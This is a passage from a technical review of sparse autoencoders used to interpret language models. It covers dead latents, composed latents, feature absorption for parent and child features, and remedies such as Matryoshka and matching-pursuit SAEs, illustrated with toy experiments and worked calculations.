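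The test for dead latents was weak, however. On the language model, a latent counted as alive if it had activated once in the last 3,000 batches, or 768,000 activation vectors. Noise could easily make a useless latent activate that often, and the team mentioned irreducible noise as a possible explanation. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) later reported large numbers of dead latents in SAEs trained on most MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. These SAEs differed from Conjecture's in several ways, including using the same directions for the encoder and the decoder, and switching to separate directions kept more latents alive. The number of dead latents thus depends heavily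 on how the SAE is built and trained, which makes it a poor way to count the features a network represents.

On real data, the combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and looked flat at around 32,000, but it had none of the peaks that marked good settings on planted data. The drop may be unrelated to features, since 1,024 latents are enough to give each neuron in the MLP layer its own. Tristan Hume, who was working on similar autoencoders at Anthropic, said his team had also seen clear elbows in the loss on synthetic data but none on real data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues later found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on language models, with no "knee" at any particular penalty. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said many more experiments would be needed to confirm it.

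Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, but that is well above the chance level in 1,024 dimensions, which is about 0.15 even when the larger dictionary has 102,400 latents. An average of 0.4 could mean that about 30% of the latents reappeared exactly and the rest matched only by chance. Readers asked for a histogram, which the post didn't include.

### Explanations for the mismatch

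The team listed many possible causes. The SAEs might have been too small or not fully trained. The planted data might have had far too few features, at two per dimension, or too narrow a spread of frequencies, and the team had not tried different levels of correlation. They had also drawn feature directions from the whole sphere, which made many entries negative, although MLP activations are usually positive. Real activations might also contain background noise that the planted data lacked.

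The most troubling possibility was that language models don't have consistent features to find. A concept might correspond to a range of nearby directions instead of a single one. The team suggested imitating this by adding jitter to the feature directions when generating the data.

One reader proposed a control that would have helped decide between these explanations. The control was to train the same SAEs on data that clearly don't contain many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussians, and see whether the diagnostics still indicate many features. The team said they would be curious to see the result.

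In *Minor sparse coding update*, published early in 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the planted data harder and used a smaller language model. They kept 512 features but put them in 64 dimensions, eight features per dimension instead of two, and replaced the exponential decay in frequency with a power law, which leaves more moderately rare features. If the average number of active features was still 5, the compressed-sensing ratio rose from 0.09 to about 0.36. The new language model had six layers, like the previous one, but its MLP activations had only 64 dimensions. The plots for planted and real data looked much more alike than before, and they came to suspect that the SAEs in the first report had been badly undertrained. But they had changed the planted data, the language model and the amount of superposition together, so it isn't clear from the comparison how much each change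 contributed to the similarity.

A sample of latents from the new language model gave encouraging but mixed results. One responded to Greek letters and another to commas after numbers, but a third responded to both mentions of equations and words about the brain.

### Two kinds of latent

Cunningham's replication provided the missing histogram, using a small six-layer transformer with 128 neurons in each MLP layer. The cosines between each latent and its closest match in a larger dictionary formed two peaks, one near 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4. Random directions would produce a peak in the lower range, since the rough formula given earlier predicts a best match of 0.33 for 1,000 random latents in 128 dimensions. So some latents reappeared almost exactly in other dictionaries, while the rest matched no better than chance. Larger dictionaries contained more of the recurring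 latents, but the number of unmatched latents grew faster, which lowered the average similarity.

This makes low average agreement much weaker evidence against the method, which could be finding some stable directions and filling the rest of a large dictionary with something else. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* speculated that the recurring latents were the "real" ones and that the others were dead latents or artefacts of noise. With longer training, the number of latents with a match above 0.9 rose significantly, but average agreement rose so slowly that the replicators couldn't tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge. Song and colleagues later reported a better result on a related measure, an agreement of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language model activations from different random seeds.

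The replication also gave slight support to using random directions as the planted features. By one measure of how many neurons a direction effectively uses, the recurring latents scored 85, the unmatched ones 83 and random vectors 82. If the recurring latents had each used just a few neurons, random directions would have imitated them poorly.

An unmatched latent in a large dictionary isn't necessarily noise, either. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) among the 768 latents in the smaller one. One of the unmatched latents responded to the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise for the larger SAE, so the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had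 missed. When both dictionaries are below the true size, disagreement between them can therefore mean that the larger SAE has learned something new, a possibility the original argument did not allow for.

### Later judgements

In a later review of the post, Sharkey said he was reasonably happy with it, since two other teams had since used sparse autoencoders on language models. He regretted the language model results, which he strongly suspected came from undertrained autoencoders. He also regretted publishing the estimate of more than 100,000 features, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings around it.

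The recovery result still holds, but for a narrower class of data than the post's summary suggested. The features in the experiment were nearly independent, lightly crowded and placed at random. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used dependent features in only two dimensions, and the SAEs learned composed latents instead of the planted features regardless of the L1 coefficient or learning rate. This also undermines the idea that agreement between SAEs is a sign of success because a dictionary can be right in only one way. If the training objective favours composed latents, SAEs trained with different settings can all learn the same ones and agree almost perfectly.

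## Features that always occur in pairs

An L1 penalty adds up how strongly the latents activate, so an SAE can lower it by using one latent where two would otherwise be active. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Demian Till (2024) argued that this encourages SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Three weeks later, a small experiment seemed to confirm his argument, although readers disputed whether the combinations it found were mistakes.

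### The saving from a composed latent

As explained earlier, when two features at right angles are both present with a coefficient of 1, a composed latent along their sum lowers the L1 cost from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. It also lowers L0, the number of active latents, from 2 to 1, and it loses nothing if the two features never occur apart and keep a fixed proportion. Till was concerned with features that also occur alone. An SAE can then keep a latent for each feature and add a third for the combination, but this saves nothing unless the first two latents stay off when the third is active. A comment under the post gives an encoder that does this for features along the two axes of a plane:

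f₁ alone: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ alone: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

both: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The samples (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each activate exactly one of these latents. The encoder works only because the coefficients are always 0 or 1. A sample of (2, 0) would also activate the third latent, which would add some f₂ that the sample doesn't contain.

Composed latents can also displace rare features. Till's example had three latents for two common features and one rare one. If the third latent represents the combination of the common features, no latent is left for the rare one. Whether this lowers the loss depends on the feature frequencies and on λ. Suppose all coefficients are 1, the rare feature always occurs alone, and the encoder can distinguish the cases. At λ = 0.1, the composed latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each sample with the common pair, while dropping the rare feature raises it by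 about 0.90 on each sample that contains that feature. Dropping the rare feature therefore lowers the total loss if the pair is more than 16 times as common. At λ = 0.3, a ratio of about 5 is enough. A weaker penalty makes rare features less likely to be dropped, but Till doubted that any penalty could be weak enough to prevent combinations and still strong enough to produce sparse codes.

More latents don't necessarily help, because the extra ones can learn further combinations of features. David Chanin and Till showed this later in 2024, in *Broken Latents*. They planted four orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present independently in 20% of samples, and trained an SAE with eight latents. Two of the four spare latents died and one duplicated another latent. The fourth pointed along the sum of two features, f₁ and f₂, and when it activated, the separate latents for those features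 switched off. f₁ and f₂ occurred together in only 4% of samples, as expected by chance. An SAE with the same directions for its encoder and decoder recovered the four features, and its spare latents died. With shared directions, a latent that decodes to f₁ can't also have the negative encoder weight on f₂ that would switch it off.

Till thought that composed latents might explain feature splitting in language models, where Bricken and colleagues had found that latents became more specific as SAEs grew. In an SAE with 512 latents, one responded to the word "the" in mathematical prose. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one responded to "the" in complex analysis and another to "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the language model's own features might be even more specific. Till suggested instead that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics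 and for topology, and that wider SAEs have room for latents that represent rarer combinations of them. Nobody could decide between these explanations without knowing the model's features.

### Two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Evan Anders, Clement Neo, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jessica Howard used planted features to test Till's argument. Their data followed an example by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which every object has one colour and one shape. They used two colours and two shapes, which gave four features and four possible pairs. They made the pairs equally likely, so each feature was present in half the samples and each pair in a quarter.

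The team took the feature directions from a toy model, of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, that learned to compress the four coefficients into two dimensions. The model stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. This causes little confusion because two colours never occur together. If red points right, blue left, circle up and square down, every red circle lands in the upper right quarter of the plane. The team was surprised that the model stored all four features, because toy models usually do this only when features are rare.

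In both conditions, the coefficients ranged uniformly from 0 to 1. In the first, the colour and shape in a sample had equal coefficients, so every sample lay on one of the two diagonals. In the second, the two coefficients were independent, so the samples filled a whole square.

The SAEs had an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. The team tried five learning rates and five penalty strengths, with each range spanning a factor of 100. They trained five SAEs at every combination, or 125 per condition. For each combination, they plotted the SAE with the lowest loss and the one whose latents came closest to each responding to a single feature.

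With equal coefficients, the SAEs mostly learned composed latents such as "red circle". At the setting the team examined most closely, only one of the five runs found any planted features. Only one setting in the whole sweep produced an SAE that mostly recovered the features, and the team suspected that the penalty at that setting was too weak to enforce sparsity.

With independent coefficients, the composed latents were cleaner, and nearly every SAE learned all four pairs. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the planted features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents. Researchers normally pick the run with the lowest loss, so they would have discarded the correct dictionary.

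### How much the penalty favours pairs

The team found it strange that composed latents were cleaner when the samples were less obviously made of pairs. The size of the L1 saving makes this even stranger. Suppose a sample contains red with coefficient a and circle with coefficient b. Latents for single features have a total activation of a + b. With latents for pairs, "red circle" activates at (a + b)/√2. If a is larger than b, "red square" also activates, at (a − b)/√2, and its downward part cancels the excess upward part of "red circle". The total is √2 times the larger of a and b. Both dictionaries reconstruct the sample exactly, and a simple encoder can compute either set of activations.

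Averaging over samples gives these L1 costs:

| Data | Feature latents | Pair latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal coefficients | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent coefficients | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent coefficients | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Composed latents lower the penalty by 29% in the first condition but only about 6% in the second, where they also don't reduce L0 because both dictionaries use two latents per sample. The penalty can explain why training favors composed latents in both conditions, but not why the result was cleaner in the condition with the smaller reduction.

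This is probably partly because training often failed to minimise the loss. Till pointed out in the comments that with equal coefficients the best latents would point exactly along the diagonals, and that few of the SAEs came close. He suspected that training was getting stuck in local minima because there were so few dimensions. Anders replied that in preliminary experiments, larger dictionaries with more features got stuck less.

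In the third experiment, shown in the last row of the table, three quarters of the samples contained just one colour or one shape, and the rest contained a pair with independent coefficients. More of the lowest-loss SAEs learned the planted features this time, but many still learned composed latents, with no clear dependence on the learning rate or the L1 penalty coefficient. The team took this as a sign of how persistent the problem is, and attributed it to the L1 penalty. But on these data the penalty is lower for the planted features than for pair latents. To represent a sample containing only red, an SAE with pair latents needs both "red circle" and "red square", whose activations sum to √2 times red's coefficient. The planted dictionary has the lower average penalty once about 22% of samples contain a single feature. The composed latents in this experiment therefore suggest a problem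 with training more than a flaw in the objective.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that trained SAEs did not merge features, even though merging is known to minimise the exact sparse-coding objective in a simple two-feature case.

### A penalty on similar directions

To discourage composed latents, Till had also proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. A latent for f₁ and a latent for f₁ + f₂ have a cosine of 0.71, while latents for f₁ and f₂ have a cosine of 0.

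Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty, and neither helped. In the first, they penalised the average cosine without taking absolute values. The four pair directions are the four feature directions rotated by 45 degrees, so both sets have the same angles between their directions. A penalty that depends only on those angles has the same value for both dictionaries.

In the second version they used absolute cosines, as Till had suggested, and some SAEs got worse. Two latents could both end up pointing right, for example, while the other two pointed up and down, leaving none to cover the left. One of the duplicates then needed to rotate to the left. The sum of its absolute cosines with the other three latents was 1 at the start and would be 1 again at the end, but it would rise to 2.12 halfway to vertical, so the penalty held the duplicate in place.

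Four directions in a plane are an unusually hard case for this idea, because they can't all be at right angles. In a higher-dimensional space, the penalty would at least distinguish f₁ and f₂ from f₁ and f₁ + f₂. One reader of Till's post tried a related penalty on a one-layer language model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 with about 17 active latents to 0.828 with about 18. This shows that the SAE's directions can be made closer to orthogonal with little loss in reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the new directions are the right ones. Chanin and Till later trained an SAE with too few latents and found that its latents were already orthogonal to one another but still mixed features.

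*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) revived the approach for SAEs on language models. It penalises high cosines between latents to reduce both composed latents and feature absorption, a related problem in which the latent for a general feature fails to activate when a more specific feature is present. Till had worried about the compute needed to compare every latent with every other, which grows with the square of the number of latents. The compute *OrtSAE* needs grows only linearly.

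### Whether the planted features were still in the data

Several readers thought that the SAEs in the colour and shape experiment had worked correctly. This objection is hard to answer when the coefficients are equal. Anders and colleagues had called this condition contrived and said that the pairs were probably a more natural description of the data. In any number of dimensions, if a colour and a shape always have the same coefficient, adding any vector v to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction leaves every sample unchanged. The data therefore determine the pairs but not the individual colour and shape directions. Anders later agreed that the real features of this dataset were not the ones he had meant to plant.

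One commenter extended the objection to independent coefficients. He argued that the activations contain no information about which directions the team had chosen, since other directions could have generated the same points. On this view, an SAE that finds four directions in two opposite pairs has succeeded, however the pairs are rotated.

With independent coefficients, the samples fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature axes, so a plot shows the orientation of the axes. A sample's position along the colour axis gives no information about its position along the shape axis, but a sample far out on one diagonal must be near zero on the other. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, could use this difference to find the planted axes. An SAE looks for sparse codes instead, and when every sample contains a pair,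 the planted dictionary gives codes no sparser than the composed one does.

Both datasets have the same variance in every direction, so another commenter's explanation, that their principal components (the directions of greatest variance) lie along the diagonals, can't be right. The same comment also gave the L1 argument, which does work. The longest samples lie on the diagonals, and pair latents reconstruct them with the lowest L1 penalty.

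It also matters what researchers want to do with the latents. The commenter who defended the SAEs thought it was enough that they had found the full number of directions. Anders agreed that the original features are easy to recover in this experiment, since "red" is an equal mixture of "red circle" and "red square", but he doubted that it would be as easy in language models. If an SAE has a separate latent for "the" in each of three contexts, it isn't obvious how to recover a feature for "the", or how to know that there is one. He eventually concluded that two sets of mutually exclusive features were not the best way to study the problem.

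### When there are many more pairs than features

The experiment was also unusual in having as many pairs as features. With N colours and N shapes, there are 2N features and N² pairs. Both numbers are 4 when N is 2, but when N is 10 there are 20 features and 100 pairs, so each feature appears in a tenth of samples and each pair in a hundredth. Anders and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to recover the features once N was large enough, though they hadn't tested how large.

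An SAE has an incentive to learn a latent for each pair of features, even if each pair is rare. When the two features have equal coefficients, having a latent for every pair reduces the L1 penalty per sample from 2 to √2 times the coefficient. An SAE with 20 latents cannot cover 100 pairs, but a much wider one could. In *Broken Latents*, a spare latent learned a chance combination of features, which suggests that wide SAEs do use some of their extra latents this way.

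Composed latents are also less useful in larger spaces when coefficients vary independently. In two dimensions, "red square" could correct the reconstruction of a red circle because square pointed in the opposite direction to circle. If all the features are at right angles, "red square" would add a square that isn't in the sample. Composed latents alone then can't reconstruct a red circle exactly unless its two coefficients are equal, so the SAE must either leave some error or learn latents for the single features too.

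Logan Riggs replied to the post that a much larger experiment had already given better results. He meant the 2022 test with 512 features in 256 dimensions and his replication of it with Cunningham, in which SAEs with suitable settings recovered nearly all the features. This fits the argument from many combinations, since two features of average frequency in those data occur together in only about one sample in 10,000. But for the same reason, the experiment hardly tests features that do come in pairs. Anders asked whether anyone had planted a few strongly correlated features that almost never occur with others, because an average over 512 features could hide a failure on two of them. Riggs agreed that someone would have to write those correlations into the generator by hand and score the affected features separately.

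Later tests with more features show that correlation doesn't always lead to composed latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) planted 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature was present in about 35% of samples and the rarest in 5%, and an average of 11 features were active per sample. A BatchTopK SAE recovered the features exactly when set to use 11 latents per sample, but mixed correlated features together when set to use 5. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so reducing total activation doesn't in itself lower the loss, and 11 latents are enough to represent every active feature in a typical sample. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no SAE that recovered all 16,384 correlated features, but those data also include superposition and a feature hierarchy, so correlation may not be the cause.

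Neither dataset contains the isolated, tightly bound pairs that Anders asked about. The closest case is a small four-feature experiment in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, in which one feature occurred together with a more common one 95% of the time. An SAE with an L1 penalty partly merged the two, and merged them much more when the penalty was four times as large.

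## Parent and child features

Many features occur only when a more general feature does. If a network has features for dogs and for animals, for example, the dog feature should be present only when the animal feature is, because every dog is an animal. Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. The parent also occurs without the child, for instance in text about horses, so the two are easier to tell apart than features that always occur together. If coefficients are fixed, samples with only the animal feature give the parent's direction, and subtracting one from a sample with both features leaves the child's direction. The data therefore determine both features, but the sparsity penalty favours a different dictionary.

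### The cheapest dictionary for animal and dog

Let f_A (animal) and f_B (dog) be orthogonal unit vectors, each with a coefficient of 1 when present. Each sample is then zero, f_A or f_A + f_B. As with the pairs in the previous section, a latent along the normalised sum lowers the L1 penalty on a sample with both features from 2 to √2. The SAE needed a third latent for this reduction when the features also occurred apart, but here two are enough because dog never occurs alone and so doesn't need its own latent.

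| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on animal alone | Activation on animal and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dictionary: animal | f_A | f_A | 1 | 1 |
| Planted dictionary: dog | f_B | f_B | 0 | 1 |
| Cheaper dictionary: animal | f_A − f_B | f_A | 1 | 0 |
| Cheaper dictionary: dog | √2 f_B | (f_A + f_B)/√2 | 0 | √2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly, but the sparser one shows feature absorption. Its animal latent has the correct decoder direction, but a negative encoder weight on the dog feature keeps it from firing whenever a dog is present. The dog latent fires exactly when a dog is present, and its decoder adds the animal direction along with the dog direction.

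No dictionary has a lower loss than the one with a latent along each nonzero sample. When decoder columns have length one, the total activation on a sample is at least the length of the reconstruction, by the triangle inequality. The two nonzero samples have lengths 1 and √2, and this dictionary reconstructs both exactly with those total activations. Allowing some error doesn't produce a better dictionary, because the best way to trade error for a smaller penalty is to shrink the reconstruction along the sample's own direction, which this dictionary can do for both samples. Plascencia credits the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) agenda, which the mathematician Lionel Levine started in 2026, with a proof that the global optimum merges two nested features.

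Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that the loss falls steadily along a path from the planted dictionary to the absorbed one. They gave the animal latent the encoder f_A − δf_B and the dog latent the decoder f_B + δf_A, and raised δ from 0 to 1. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the L1 penalty on a dog sample falls from 2 to 1. It reaches 1 only because they let the dog latent's decoder grow longer. With the decoder's length fixed at one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, to √2. Gradient descent that started at the planted dictionary would therefore move away from it.

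Dorrell (2026) gives a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, which studies the same L1 objective without restricting the encoder. He found that no optimal dictionary has a latent that turns on only when another is active. A dictionary that faithfully represents a parent and child therefore can't be optimal, since its dog latent would turn on only when its animal latent was active.

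His condition is easy to check with two latents. One latent's activation is rescaled by subtracting its mean and dividing by that mean, so that zero becomes −1. On the samples where the other latent is inactive, the range of these rescaled values must include the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions. In the planted dictionary, the dog latent is always inactive when the animal latent is, so the only rescaled value is −1. The condition fails because the directions are at right angles, which requires a value of 0. In the absorbed dictionary, the dog latent can be active or inactive when the animal latent is inactive. If dogs appear in 5% of samples, the rescaled values range from −1 to 19, which includes the required −0.71. The condition also holds with the latents swapped.

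### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with a coefficient of 1. One feature was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. The SAE had four latents, and they trained it with an L1 penalty on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, it recovered all four perfectly.

They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. In the terms used above, the common feature is animal and the rarer one is dog. The SAE learned the absorbed dictionary, with a negative dog component in the animal latent's encoder and the sum of both features in the dog latent's decoder. The other two features were unaffected. Because the frequencies and directions were the same as before, the change must come from restricting dog to occur only with animal.

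Decoder cosine and recall reveal faults in different latents. The animal latent's decoder has a cosine of 1 with its feature, but the latent does not fire on a fifth of the samples that contain an animal, so its recall is 0.8. The dog latent detects its feature without error, but its decoder has a cosine of only 0.71 with that feature. Checking only decoder directions would therefore miss the animal latent's fault.

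Absorption became partial when the strength of the animal feature varied, with a variance of 0.1. On a sample with both features at 1, the dog latent activated at 1.27 and the animal latent at 0.22. If the reconstruction is exact, the dog latent's decoder was about 0.61 animal and 0.79 dog. A larger animal component would have made the reconstruction overshoot when animal was weak, because the animal latent can't go negative to subtract the excess. The animal latent was already inactive with animal at 0.75.

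The team also let dog appear without animal in 5% of dog's occurrences, as in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. The animal latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 when animal appeared alone to 0.67 when dog was also present. The same reasoning as before implies that the dog latent's decoder was about 0.31 animal and 0.95 dog, which tilts it about 18 degrees from the dog feature toward the animal feature. When dog appeared alone, the dog latent therefore added about 0.3 of the absent animal feature to the reconstruction.

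How far the latent should lean depends on the penalty. If a share q of dog samples lack the parent, leaning by a small angle φ saves about λφ on each of the others and adds an error of about φ² on each exception. The best angle, in radians, is

φ ≈ λ(1 − q)/(2q)

Any positive penalty favours full absorption when there are no exceptions, but even a few exceptions make absorption shrink as the penalty shrinks. At q = 0.05, a lean of 18 degrees requires a λ of about 0.03, roughly a thousand times the coefficient of 0.00003 listed for the main experiment. This gap may arise because the code scales the loss differently or because training did not reach the optimum.

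Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 orthogonal features, with animal present in 40% of samples, dog in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of samples. They allowed an average of two active latents per sample and again found clear absorption. The planted dictionary needs an average of 2.14 latents per sample and the absorbed one needs 1.90, so only the absorbed dictionary stays within the limit. With a limit of three, both would, and absorption would no longer give a lower reconstruction loss.

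The same team found absorption in every language model SAE they tested. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, an SAE latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" supplied the first-letter direction instead.

### When the parent has no latent at all

Feature splitting is a related problem, and a planted tree shows how it differs. Suppose animal always comes with exactly one of dog, cat and horse, and all coefficients are 1. There are four features but only three distinct nonzero samples. By the triangle inequality, the lowest-loss dictionary has one latent along each sample (animal plus dog, animal plus cat, and animal plus horse). No latent represents animal alone, and a fourth latent would not lower the loss. Animal has a cosine of 0.71 with all three latents, and each child has a cosine of 0.71 with one.

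If animal sometimes occurs without any of the three, a fourth latent becomes useful, and the loss is lowest if that latent activates only for animals other than dogs, cats and horses. This is called absorption. In this tree, absorption occurs instead of splitting when the parent sometimes occurs without its children and the SAE has a latent available for those samples.

Splitting is usually easier to work with than absorption. A researcher who has found the three latents can detect animals by checking whether any of them is active. An absorbed latent is more misleading because it activates on many animals and seems to detect all of them until someone tests it on dogs.

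Splitting is also less clearly a mistake than absorption. If animal never occurs without one of the three children, the data don't determine its direction, for the same reason as with colours and shapes that had equal coefficients. In the case of absorption, some samples contain animal alone, and these show its direction.

Dorrell's theory suggests that wider SAEs will keep splitting features. As the number of latents grows, the optimal dictionary approaches one latent for every ray of data, meaning every distinct direction in which samples lie. With fixed coefficients, each combination of features is a separate ray, whatever tree produced it. In his analysis, mutually exclusive categories such as dog and cat are stable when their directions are at right angles, so the parent feature is lost instead.

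### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to protect the parent by changing the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes, such as the first 10 latents, the first 50 and all 200. Each prefix has to reconstruct the sample by itself, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. General features are useful in more samples, so they tend to take the early positions.

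An example with two latents, animal first and dog second, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose one prefix contains only the animal latent. If that latent is active on a dog sample, the prefix misses only the dog feature and has a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the prefix misses both features and has an error of 2. At λ = 0.1, with the penalty applied to each prefix, turning the latent off lowers the penalty by about 0.06 in the full SAE and 0.1 in the prefix, far less than the added error of 1.

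However, this protection exists only if some prefix ends between the parent and the child. If both latents first appear in the same prefix, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and the loss penalizes absorption no more than before. Short prefixes also distort the latents they contain. With the frequencies used by Chanin and colleagues, and ignoring biases, a single latent reconstructs best when it points about 13 degrees from animal towards dog. This is a small case of feature hedging, which the next section covers.

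Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on a planted tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was either absent or present with a fixed strength. The tree also had a root that was always present, which they didn't count. A child could occur only with its parent, with a set probability for each link, and some siblings were mutually exclusive. On average, 1.23 features were active per sample. The researchers trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps of 200 samples. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten prefix lengths at random for every batch, so they didn't have to know where the levels of the tree began.

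In the ordinary SAE, parent latents did not activate when their children were active, and child latents pointed partly along their parents. The Matryoshka latents stayed active and lined up with the planted features, apart from small overlaps. But the comparison may have been uneven. Only the Matryoshka SAE's training details list a controller that steered sparsity towards the true average of 1.2338 active features. Some of the Matryoshka SAE's advantage could therefore come from having the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network.

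The same team also tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested sizes up to 65,536 latents. Training took about 50% longer. At 40 active latents per input, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. But its absorption rate on the first-letter test was only 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations at once. The matching-pursuit SAE, which takes its name from an older algorithm in signal processing, chooses latents one after another:

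1. Start with the whole sample as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Use that inner product as the latent's activation, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. With the planted dictionary, a sample containing animal and dog is encoded in two steps. The first removes one feature, and the second finds the other in the residual. Each latent also uses the same direction for detection and reconstruction, so the animal latent can't learn a separate negative weight on dog.

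Absorption is still possible, though. With the absorbed dictionary, f_A + f_B has an inner product of 1 with the animal latent and 1.41 with the composed one, so the encoder picks the composed latent and finishes in one step. Animal alone also takes one step. If the SAE is allowed only one step, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs both inputs perfectly and the planted one doesn't. With two steps, both dictionaries do.

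The two dictionaries give different errors when the features vary in strength. If animal is present at 1 and dog at 0.5, matching pursuit with the planted dictionary still reconstructs the sample exactly after two steps. With the absorbed dictionary, it first picks the composed latent, which adds too much dog. After the second step, the squared error is still 0.0625, or 5% of the sample's squared length. Matching pursuit therefore favours the planted features when they are at right angles, they vary in strength and there are enough steps to choose each one separately.

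*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested SAEs on a synthetic tree of features. Features at different levels were exactly at right angles, while features at the same level overlapped by an amount the researchers varied. They reported the median of two errors over 10 runs. The first was how far the learned overlaps within a level departed from the planted ones, and the second was how far the learned overlaps between levels departed from zero. Of the SAEs tested, including some trained with a hierarchical loss, only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both parts of the structure.

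Sequential selection also lets a user add steps after training, and each extra step either lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. It requires more computation, because a plain implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step.

### A boundary for losing the children

In absorption, the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where the parent feature is present. A strong enough sparsity penalty can instead remove the children's latents and keep only the parent's. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for when this lowers the training loss. They also call this absorption, but it is a different failure from the one Chanin and colleagues described.

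In their generator, every active child adds a shared parent direction v plus its own direction rᵢ, scaled by α. All these directions are at right angles. A sample with k active children is therefore

x = kv + α Σ rᵢ

They charged λ for each active latent, whatever its strength, and compared two ways to code the sample. One latent per child, along v + αrᵢ, gives no error and costs λk. A single latent along v costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

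λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1, the boundary is 2 for two active children and about 1.1 for ten. With one active child, there is no finite boundary, because the penalty on the child's own latent is no larger than the penalty on the parent's. The formula therefore does not predict when "starts with S" will fail to activate on "short".

If the planted features are v and the separate directions rᵢ, the autoencoder doesn't recover them on either side of the boundary. Every child latent includes the parent direction below the boundary (splitting), and the dictionary has no child directions above it. Representing v and each rᵢ separately takes k + 1 latents, one more than the split dictionary, and doesn't lower the error.

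Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula by computing both costs on 20,000 samples for each of 30 combinations of family size and α². The predicted boundary was never off by more than 5.3%. This is weak evidence about SAEs, because the check compares the same two costs that define the formula. A harder test used trained TopK SAEs, which matched the prediction to within one active latent in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had 16 children per family, and in them the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions. This result is closer to the planted features than either outcome in the formula.

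They also predicted that the boundary would be lower for Matryoshka SAEs. If the smallest prefix holds one latent on the parent direction, representing a child's own direction is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the boundary drops to α². They offer this as a heuristic and report that their synthetic runs showed the shift. Below this boundary, a Matryoshka SAE would have a parent latent and separate child latents, as planted. With two active children, it would begin to lose the child latents at half the penalty that marks the boundary for an ordinary SAE, so protecting the parent makes the children easier to lose, at least under this kind of penalty.

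### Remedies and the trees that test them

Each of the two remedies did well on a tree that suited it. In any tree of this kind, a parent is at least as common as its child, which is the order that Matryoshka training encourages. The matching-pursuit test put parents and children at right angles, a choice that *From Flat to Hierarchical* defends with evidence that language models also place parent and child concepts in orthogonal subspaces. But this geometry also suits the encoder. It removes each chosen direction before it looks for the next, and when the directions are orthogonal, subtracting the parent does no damage to the child.

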